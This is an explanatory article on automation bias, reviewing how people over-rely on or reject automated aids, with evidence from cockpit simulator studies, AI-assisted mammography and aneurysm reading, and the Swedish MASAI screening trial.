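# Automation bias: when people accept AI output as fact, and what speed and volume do to their judgement

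## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is people's tendency to favour an automated system's output and give too little weight to evidence that contradicts it. The system may be a cockpit alarm, a spell-checker, a program that suggests diagnoses to doctors, or a chatbot. Researchers call these systems decision aids, or aids for short. An aid gives a person a warning, score, match, answer or recommendation, and the person decides what to do with it. Psychologists first studied the bias in aviation and later in medicine, and over the past decade they have also looked for it among people who work with AI.

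Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues named automation bias in the 1990s after studies in simulated cockpits. Their definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in an investigation of hiring software, describes people who use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They use the aid as a mental shortcut and stop looking at other information.

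Automation bias is a tendency, so a single decision cannot reveal it, though it can show over-reliance, which means following an aid when it is wrong and the person could have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an aid when it is right. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, treat both as failures to match trust to a system's real accuracy. Some researchers define over-reliance more loosely. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, count any agreement with an AI that is wrong. This is easier to measure, but it includes people who could not have known better.

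### Commission and omission errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong output, as when a driver follows her satnav past a no-entry sign into a one-way street. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a man rereads his job application, sees no red underlining, and sends it off with "manger" where he meant "manager". The driver had contrary evidence in front of her, whereas the applicant would have had to look for it unprompted.

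*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes a commission error by a hospital nurse who had the correct information. The order was for 300 mg of Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug, but a pharmacy staff member accepted diltiazem, a heart drug with a similar name, in the order-entry system. The patient's handwritten medication record on the ward was correct, and a nurse had checked and cosigned it. The nurse who fetched the drug noticed that the record and the dispensing cabinet's screen disagreed, and followed the screen. The patient received one dose of diltiazem. Staff caught the mistake the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

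The cabinet's screen showed only what the pharmacy had entered, with no independent check of what the patient needed. So the nurse was in effect choosing between two pieces of human clerical work, and trusted the one on the screen more.

Some researchers use a separate term, automation complacency, for monitoring an aid too loosely because it seems reliable. Others think it overlaps so much with automation bias that the distinction is of little use, and Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably.

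### Counting reversals

To show that an aid changed somebody's mind for the worse, a researcher has to know what the person thought beforehand. In the usual experiment, a participant therefore answers a question alone, sees the aid's advice, and answers again. Researchers look for cases where the first answer is correct, the advice is wrong, and the second answer is wrong. Medical researchers call this a negative consultation, though "reversal" is a plainer term.

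The standard figures come from a systematic review of 74 studies that Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt published in 2012. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), shows how they were calculated. She considers reversals, where people change a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice, the clearest measure of the bias, because a count of all wrong answers after wrong advice would include people who held the same wrong opinion before they saw the advice.

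Four studies of clinicians reported reversals, where a correct answer is dropped for a wrong one, in 6% to 11% of cases. In 1999, Friedman and colleagues had doctors work through cases with two diagnostic programs. The doctors dropped a correct diagnosis for a wrong one in 6% of cases and gained a correct diagnosis they had missed in 12%, so the programs helped on balance. Westbrook and colleagues found reversals in 7% of cases, in a study where the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%. Berner and colleagues counted 21 in 272, about 8%. McKibbon and Fridsma found 11%, but their doctors looked things up in electronic resources they chose themselves, which is quite different from receiving a recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in microscope images.

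These percentages look small partly because the denominator is usually every case in the study. That includes cases where the aid was right and cases where the doctor was wrong from the start, and wrong advice cannot displace a right answer in either. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 British general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 simulated cases, before and after seeing advice that was wrong 30% of the time. They changed a correct prescription to a wrong one in 27 of the 520 cases, or 5.2%. But only about 156 cases came with wrong advice. If the doctors were initially right in half of those, as they were overall, they had about 78 correct answers to lose and lost about a third of them. Their accuracy still rose, from 50.4% to 58.3%, because the advice led them to correct more prescriptions than it led them to get wrong.

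A reversal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the aid's error rate, and Goddard found that studies rarely stated one. The four studies behind the 6–11% range also had no control group for this outcome. Some doctors would presumably switch from a right answer to a wrong one if they were asked the same hard question twice with no aid in between. The measure is also of little use for studying omission errors, because it only covers cases where somebody has read the aid's advice. When the answer is a number, researchers can instead use a graded measure called the weight of advice, which captures how far a person's estimate moves towards the aid's.

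### Where the 26% comes from

Another figure often cited in this literature is that wrong output from an aid raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The calculation comes from the 2012 review, and Goddard's thesis gives the numbers behind it. Rosbach and colleagues instead credit it to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, and PSQH credits it to a 2014 paper by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt.

Goddard pooled four experiments that compared clinicians who had a computer's output with clinicians who did the same task without it. Three used electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, with or without a computer's misreading attached. In the fourth, nurses looked for medication errors in children's infusions, using either computer-generated or handwritten orders. Clinicians made errors in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the computer's output and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it.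 After Goddard weighted the four studies, the risk of error was 1.26 times as high with the output as without it (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

The 26% is a relative increase. In absolute terms, it amounts to about 12 extra wrong decisions per 100, on tasks that clinicians got wrong four times in ten without a computer. It does not mean that people follow wrong advice 26% of the time. The evidence is also limited to four experiments, the newest from 2009, and none of them involved anything like a modern chatbot.

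### When a check is worth making

Reversals and risk ratios count the harm that follows from trusting a wrong output. They leave open whether the person should have checked it, since checking takes time and most outputs of a decent aid are right. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the aid is wrong, d the chance that a check finds and corrects the error, L the loss from an uncorrected error, and c the time and effort the check takes. Every check takes c, but it avoids L only when the aid is wrong and the check corrects the error.

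Suppose an aid is wrong in one case in ten, a check catches six errors in ten, and an uncaught error leads to 300 minutes of rework. On average, a check saves 0.1 × 0.6 × 300 = 18 minutes of rework, so a check that takes ten minutes is worth making.

Time pressure raises c because it forces people to take checking time from other work. On a quiet afternoon, c for a ten-minute check is ten minutes. With a queue of cases and a five o'clock deadline, the same check may displace work worth twice as much per minute. That raises c to 20 minutes, which is more than the expected saving of 18, so the check is no longer worthwhile. Time pressure can also lower d. If a rushed check catches only three errors in ten, the expected saving falls from 18 minutes to nine.

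The p in the rule is the chance of an error in the case at hand, given everything the person can see, and it can be far from the aid's average error rate. Even if the dispensing cabinet very rarely showed the wrong drug, the nurse had seen that the screen and the written record named different drugs, so one of them had to be wrong. L was a patient's safety, and c was probably a call to the pharmacy. The word bias fits here because the nurse had seen contrary evidence that should have raised p sharply.

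L and c can fall on different people, as in the nurse's case, where checking would have taken the nurse's time but the patient bore the loss. People who consider only their own time and losses will skip checks that are well worth making when everyone's losses are counted.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes, but it did in hard ones, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze alone. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance further, as did a larger payment for right answers. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice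 rather than an inevitable flaw in human thinking. Mazes suit that theory well, though, because anyone can check a path by tracing it, and few diagnoses or legal judgements are as easy to verify.

A larger experiment had similar results. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants reviewed labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction meant extra work. Participants who were more sceptical of AI were also more accurate, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers could vary the work but not the scepticism.

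For ordinary users, checking an answer can take money as well as time. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a study of the work people do to make AI usable, describes places where people who check a chatbot's answer must pay for expensive mobile data on an unreliable connection, and then find that the authoritative source is behind a paywall. Someone in that position who accepts the answer may be making a reasonable decision, even if the result is bad.

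### When agreeing is the right thing to do

The rule counts only the benefits of checking, but a reviewer can also overturn a correct answer. For example, a reviewer might correct 60% of an aid's errors but wrongly overturn 5% of its correct answers, first with an aid that is right 90% of the time and then with one that is right 98% of the time.

| Per 1,000 cases | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 98% of the time |
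|---|---|---|
| Aid's errors | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 60 | 12 |
| Correct answers the reviewer overturns | 45 | 49 |
| Cases the pair gets right | 915 (91.5%) | 943 (94.3%) |

The reviewer raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points with the weaker aid but lowers it by 3.7 with the better one. The reviewer's skill is the same in both cases, but the better aid leaves fewer errors to find and more correct answers to spoil. This reviewer would break even with an aid that is right about 92.3% of the time. To improve on the 98% aid, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about 1.2% of its correct answers.

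The same correction lowers the earlier estimate of how much time a check saves. If wrongly overturning an answer also wastes 300 minutes, checking the 90% aid saves 4.5 minutes per case, compared with 18 under the simple rule. A ten-minute check then takes longer than the time it saves, even on a quiet afternoon.

Agreeing with a machine is therefore not in itself a bias. A reviewer who accepted 99% of an aid's outputs may have been negligent or may have shown excellent judgement, and nobody can tell which without knowing how often the aid was right and what else the reviewer could see. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), an experiment on spotting faults, argues that over-reliance has no meaning until someone defines the optimal amount of checking. It also cites evidence that people often make results worse when they step in to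 improve on the automation. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that where an AI is much better than the people who use it, removing the people altogether may produce the highest score.

That argument is limited because the table treats every error as equally serious. A reviewer who catches only the few disastrous ones may be worth keeping at 98% or higher. The table also assumes that the reviewer's habits stay fixed, but they change with the aid. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, highly accurate automation is known to increase the rate of automation bias, which makes clinicians even less able to notice a failure. A better aid would then lower d along with p. The total number of errors may still fall, but a larger share of those that remain will get past the reviewer.

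### Algorithm aversion

People also err in the opposite direction by rejecting advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person, a tendency called algorithm aversion. This seems to be partly because they hold a mistake against a program more than against a person, even when the program makes fewer mistakes. They are also warier of algorithms in medical and moral decisions than in choosing a film. The evidence is mixed, however. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement, a result known as algorithm appreciation.

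When Goddard surveyed research in medicine, she found far more work on under-reliance, where clinicians do not use their aids, than on clinicians who trusted them too much. She also noted that hospital staff routinely disable or ignore the alarms on monitoring devices. Frequent false alarms can make this sensible most of the time, but staff may then miss a real emergency.

The same person can show both tendencies. Romeo and Conti describe research in which people who were confident in their own judgement, and knew little about how AI works, relied too much on models that agreed with them and too little on models that might have corrected them. This makes the two tendencies hard to treat separately. Vasconcelos and colleagues recount an earlier experiment that used measures to make people think before accepting an AI's answer, such as making them wait for the explanation. Participants followed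 fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones.

### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the broadest recent assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. They conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. They class it as a risk to human autonomy, on the grounds that it discourages people from reasoning and checking for themselves.

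Bengio and colleagues find automation bias "in some contexts", and they report that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Their main example is the labelling experiment with 2,784 participants. They also cite a study in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted both the opinions in the text and the writers' own. Counting right and wrong answers would not detect this effect. In another study, clinicians who had worked with AI for several months became worse at detecting tumours without it. If that holds more widely, long use of an aid weakens the skill people need to check its output.

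The possible remedies they list include accurate expectations of how a system performs, more accountability for decisions, and "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. They think the usefulness of these measures depends heavily on context, and point out that people often hand work to AI because it is convenient, so a rule that makes them do without it also takes away that convenience. Much of the evidence they would need to go further does not exist yet, because few studies follow the same people over long periods and outside researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems.

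## Pilots and a false engine-fire warning

By the 1990s aircraft manufacturers were building "glass cockpits", in which screens replaced most of the dials and a flight management computer could steer the aircraft, plan fuel-efficient routes and check for faults. Regulators and the industry encouraged the change because human error contributed to so many accidents. Two psychologists, Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, suspected that the new equipment would also cause new kinds of error. They tested professional pilots in simulators, and students on a much simpler flying task.

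### The fire that pilots remembered

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots who already flew glass-cockpit aircraft. The pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). One display showed engine readings and warnings, and the researchers programmed it to show an engine-fire warning when there was no fire. Before the flights, they had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would help confirm a fire.

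Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So they knew the right procedure, and they could have checked the warning just by looking at instruments in the same cockpit.

When the researchers asked pilots to explain the decision, some described confirming signs that the simulator had never shown. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory". Pilots in this study and in a later one with two-person crews remembered several indicators of a fire and used them to justify the shutdown. Mosier thinks experience can work against a pilot here, because someone who knows what an engine fire looks like can see a single message and fill in the other signs he expects.

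This is more serious than a skipped check. A pilot who knows that he acted on one message can still have doubts and look at the other instruments. But if the warning has led him to believe that several instruments agree, he has no reason to look again at the ones that could show it was false. Asking people whether they checked is also unreliable, because an honest pilot could report a thorough check that never happened. The researchers knew what the instruments had shown only because they had programmed the simulator.

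However, the pilots described these signs after they had shut down the engine. They may have believed at the time that the signs were there, or they may have misremembered later in a way that justified their decision. Only a belief held at the time would explain the shutdown, and interviews after the flight cannot show which happened.

The false-fire trial also had no comparison group of pilots without the warning system. Aviation Today describes a separate study that did compare equipment. In it, 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's state automatically.

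### Students with and without an aid

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA published a fuller comparison, with 80 students. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, each student flew eight sessions of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges. If a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to respond.

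Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and displayed the button to press. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but could fail, and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
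| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid therefore did better overall, getting about 11 more events right where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the benefit would have disappeared once it failed on roughly one event in five.

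The 65% figure is more surprising, because the students had an accurate gauge or map on the same screen and knew that it was accurate. Only one of the 39 students in this analysis resisted all six wrong instructions, and nine followed all six.

On average, the students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so an inflated opinion of it does not seem to explain their errors. They estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for each was 94%. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors of both kinds. But a general belief that the aid was fallible evidently did not make students look at the gauge when it mattered.

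### Accountability, training and a second crew member

If people neglect to check because nobody will ask them about it, holding them accountable should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), and found less automation bias among those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

In the 1998 study, however, Mosier and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable for how they used the automation, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already reported the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. Feeling accountable may make pilots check more, or careful pilots may be more likely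 both to check and to feel accountable. Pilots may also already feel so responsible for their work that an experimenter's instruction adds little.

Skitka and her colleagues tested whether a second crew member, like the second pilot on an airliner, would reduce errors. They compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped to watch the displays and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Across the whole experiment, crews followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events.

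An experiment of this size could easily miss a small benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one. If each person followed a wrong instruction 54% of the time, the experiment's average, and two people checked independently, both would fail only 29% of the time, and pairs would follow about 1.8 wrong instructions instead of 3.25. The experiment found no drop close to that size. Two people aren't checking independently if they look at the same message and each assumes that the other is watching the gauges. The multiplication problems may have contributed too, since a co-pilot with nothing else to do might have caught more.

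The same experiment tested three kinds of training. Students who learned only that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. A second group learned that they must check and followed 3.31, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. The third group also learned about automation bias and the errors it leads to, and followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to every message on the screen had no effect.

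None of the training reduced the number of events people missed when the aid was silent, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported when they published the crew experiment. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction appears on the screen, where a trained person can decide to check it, while nothing prompts a check when the aid misses an event. The only defence then is to watch the gauges the whole time.

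### Why people stop looking

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, had explained why people do this badly in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the human operator with the rest, which is largely monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. But even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators also lose skill at work they no longer do by hand, so they are out of practice when they have to take over, probably in an emergency. Better automation makes both problems worse, because it gives operators less to see and less practice. Flight Safety Foundation (1989) described the same problem in the cockpit, where computers had become so reliable that monitoring them was "a classic vigilance task".

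Bainbridge's argument about watching an uneventful screen fits the missed events well. It fits the false fire less well, because the pilots had a warning in front of them and did not test it.

Skitka attributes this partly to people saving effort by taking the easiest acceptable route to a decision, which is usually to accept the computer's answer. The student results support this only in part. If the aid had saved the students much effort, they could have put it into the joystick task, yet they tracked the target no better than students without the aid. They also found the work just as difficult and reported trying just as hard. Glancing at a gauge takes so little effort that people seem unlikely to skip it deliberately to save effort.

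She also thinks people treat the computer as a member of the team. People tend to work less hard in a group than alone. They clap and cheer less loudly, and in one experiment people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The students who agreed most strongly that the aid had let them offload responsibility also followed more of its wrong instructions. The correlation was 0.66, which is high for this sort of research. But the students answered the question after the session, when those who had relied on the aid had good reason to agree.

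In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias mainly in terms of attention. When an aid works well and other tasks compete for a person's time, attention shifts from the raw instruments to those tasks. They argued that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions alone cannot reliably prevent it. On this account, people who follow a wrong instruction have usually failed to take in the gauge, rather than weighed it against the computer and chosen the computer.

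Skitka tested this by giving people the instrument readings so that they didn't have to look for them. Across three written scenarios, a total of 200 students read that a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about a fault in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear reactor. They also read how reliable each source was, then chose what to do. On average, students showed no preference for the computer in any of the scenarios. In the aircraft scenario, most followed the more reliable source. So people seem willing to believe a gauge when they are shown its reading. This is encouraging for designers, because making instrument readings more prominent is easier than changing what people trust.

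The pilots may have shut down the engine partly out of caution about a possible fire, as well as trust in the computer. In the reactor case, students tended to follow whichever source, computer or gauges, indicated the need for an emergency shutdown, and the tendency was stronger when a missed fault could have released radiation. The false fire message came from a computer, but it also warned of a danger that needed urgent action and could destroy the aircraft.

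In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had participants run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. This task is closer to work in a real control room than written scenarios, which cannot show where people look. An aid diagnoses faults, and operators must click to see the readings needed to test its diagnosis, so researchers can record who checked what. In two earlier experiments with this kind of task, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not looked up the readings that would have exposed the error. Only a minority of the people who checked all the necessary readings accepted the wrong diagnosis.

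That minority is important because a failure to look cannot explain it. Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can follow a wrong instruction because they do not check, check but discount what they find, or look at the contrary reading without taking it in. The last of these could also produce a phantom memory. A pilot who glanced at the engine instruments while expecting a fire might honestly remember both the glance and the fire. Eye-tracking studies of doctors reading mammograms have since looked for the same effect.

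### What planted failures can show

Researchers have to plant failures because real ones are too rare to wait for. In the student experiment, the aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes of flying, or once every five and a half minutes, which no airline would accept from a warning system. Planting failures also lets researchers know what the right answer was and what the screen showed. Without that knowledge, nobody could have discovered the phantom memories.

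The error rates do not carry over to real flights, and it is hard to say whether they are too high or too low. Manzey and colleagues found that people who had experienced a failure became more careful, and that one failure changed behaviour more than a run of good performance. Pilots who have never seen a false fire warning may therefore be less likely to question one than people in an experiment full of failures. On the other hand, the students took part for course credit and lost nothing when they were wrong, and larger rewards for accuracy reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The students' gauges were also guaranteed to be right, whereas real instruments can fail too, so a pilot who sees a conflict has to work out which source is at fault.

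The comparison between people with and without an aid is much more reliable than any single percentage, because both groups dealt with the same events. The finding has also held up with professionals. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. Compared with having no aid, an aid that identified the problem led to more correct decisions when it was right and fewer when it was wrong. Many pilots followed the wrong advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that it was mistaken. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do.

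Simulator studies cannot settle which explanation is right, because an engine shutdown looks the same whether the pilot skipped the check to save effort, left it to the computer or a colleague, or looked at the indicators without noticing what they showed. Researchers can, however, vary one condition at a time. In 2007 Mosier and another team gave pilots conflicting information about a fault and varied how quickly they had to diagnose it. The conflict by itself made pilots take longer, look at more information and double-check more of it. Under time pressure they searched significantly less thoroughly, missed relevant information and diagnosed the fault less accurately. Time pressure did the most harm when the indicators disagreed, which is when a thorough check would have been most useful.

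## Doctors given wrong diagnostic advice by AI

Researchers can give doctors wrong diagnostic advice as easily as they can show pilots wrong advice on a cockpit display. Much of their work uses mammograms, the X-rays that radiologists check for breast cancer. Screening programmes produce huge numbers of mammograms, commercial AI systems already mark suspicious areas on them, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows whether the patient had cancer. Newer experiments give doctors written cases with advice from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot.

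### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the patient's next step. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had supplied them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

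| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group of radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Dratsch had expected wrong AI suggestions to sway junior radiologists, but was surprised that they also affected people with that much experience.

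When the AI's suggestions were correct, all three groups of radiologists scored about 80%. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists got more than twice as many right as the least experienced. Correct suggestions may have raised the least experienced to the level of the most experienced, but there is no way to confirm this from the study because, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI.

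The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore compares accuracy with correct advice to accuracy with wrong advice, and probably overstates the harm wrong advice does. If the least experienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, for example, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and correct advice raised it by about 20. They were especially likely to follow suggested ratings that were too high, which in a clinic could mean needless tests for healthy women.

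In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once without AI and once with a commercial AI program called mdbrain. On ten of the scans, the program had marked at least one harmless piece of blood vessel as an aneurysm.

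Trainees with at most a year of experience in brain imaging rated these harmless places as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings without the program, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced radiologists did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. But the trainees also gained the most from the program, which raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. A hospital that withheld the program from trainees to protect them from false alarms would lose that benefit.

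Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up anything the program marked, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. In a study that recorded only what doctors recommended, such a decision would look like automation bias even though the doctor had not accepted the program's output as fact.

Junior trainees were also more easily misled than senior ones in a test with written reports. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 fictional cases that ChatGPT-4 Turbo had written and two radiologists had checked. Each case included an "AI estimated malignancy risk", which was right for some trainees and wrong for others. Junior trainees chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate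 was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Senior trainees scored 90.7% and 89.3%.

The wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the correct ones, so they conflicted sharply with the findings in the report. The senior trainees noticed, and their median confidence in the wrong estimates was one on a scale of one to five. The juniors' median confidence was only three, yet their decisions still got worse.

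### Cancers that the AI missed

An experienced doctor can judge an AI's wrong rating or false alarm, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is nothing on the screen to judge. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with ten people who read mammograms for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI while the researchers tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, the readers examined the same images with Lunit, a commercial system that marks suspicious regions and gives each a score of up to 100.

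Forty of the mammograms came from women with cancer, and Lunit had missed 14 of those cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Despite their long experience, the readers missed many cancers in the second reading that they had been able to find in the first.

The students in Skitka and colleagues' study had also missed events that their aid did not announce, regardless of their training. The radiologists in the aneurysm study worried little about misses. Many assumed that the makers of commercial software had tuned it to catch as much as possible, and saw their own job as ruling out the false alarms.

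The eye-tracking offers a partial explanation. On the cancers that Lunit missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected tumours to reduced search effort when the AI had not highlighted the right area (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while detection fell by nearly half. The rate also covers the whole image, so it cannot show whether a reader looked at the tumour. Some readers may have looked at it and judged it harmless because Lunit had not marked it. Manzey and colleagues had found something similar in their simulated space capsule, where a minority of people looked up the readings that contradicted the wrong diagnosis and still accepted it.

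The readers did better with Lunit on 14 other images, all normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 39% of these, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one woman's mammogram with three false marks, which scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to call her back for tests when they read it without Lunit, but only two did when they saw the marks, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

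Alternatively, readers may have become more reluctant to call women back in the second round, which would make them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Every reader did the round with AI second, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed in those six weeks.

### Why the Swedish screening trial found a benefit

The best evidence from real screening suggests the opposite. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without it, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the AI group, the AI system Transpara (version 1.7.0) first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

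Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), while those in the group without AI found 262 (5.0 per 1,000). The AI group had about the same rate of false alarms and needed 44% fewer readings.

The extra detections do not seem to have come with more missed cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it.

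These results are compatible with the laboratory results. Taib and colleagues' 39% applies only to cancers that the AI missed, while the Swedish figures cover every woman screened, most of whom had a correct AI result. AI marks draw a radiologist's attention, which helps when the marks are in the right place. In an earlier eye-tracking study announced by RSNA (2025), radiologists using AI detected cancer more accurately and gave more attention to suspicious areas.

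The number of planted errors also strongly affects the results. Lunit missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%) in the eye-tracking test because the researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that it got wrong. If readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on 35% of cancers, they lose about 11 points overall. If the AI missed only one cancer in ten, the same loss would lower overall sensitivity by about three points, and a little help with the other nine could easily outweigh it. In the main test of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes this as far above the error rate of systems in clinical use.

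However, rare errors may each do more harm, because people become less wary of an aid they seldom see fail. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She suggests that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images from women like its own patients.

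The Swedish researchers also hid Transpara's marks at first, though not its overall risk score, and told radiologists to turn the marks on only at the end of their own reading. Radiologists in the aneurysm study were told to look at the program's marks first. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends the Swedish order in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* and calls it the easiest protection against anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees. The Swedish trial did not compare the two orders, so it cannot show how much reading first helped.

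Radiologists in the trial were told to defer to the AI on the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, calling the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from radiologists following the AI despite doubts they would otherwise have acted on.

The trial has not yet shown what happened when Transpara was wrong. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, described a way to find out in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto). Her team is running Transpara on the mammograms of women in the group without AI, whose radiologists never saw its scores. The team can then compare how often radiologists with and without AI missed cancers in women with low scores. This would repeat the laboratory test with naturally occurring errors.

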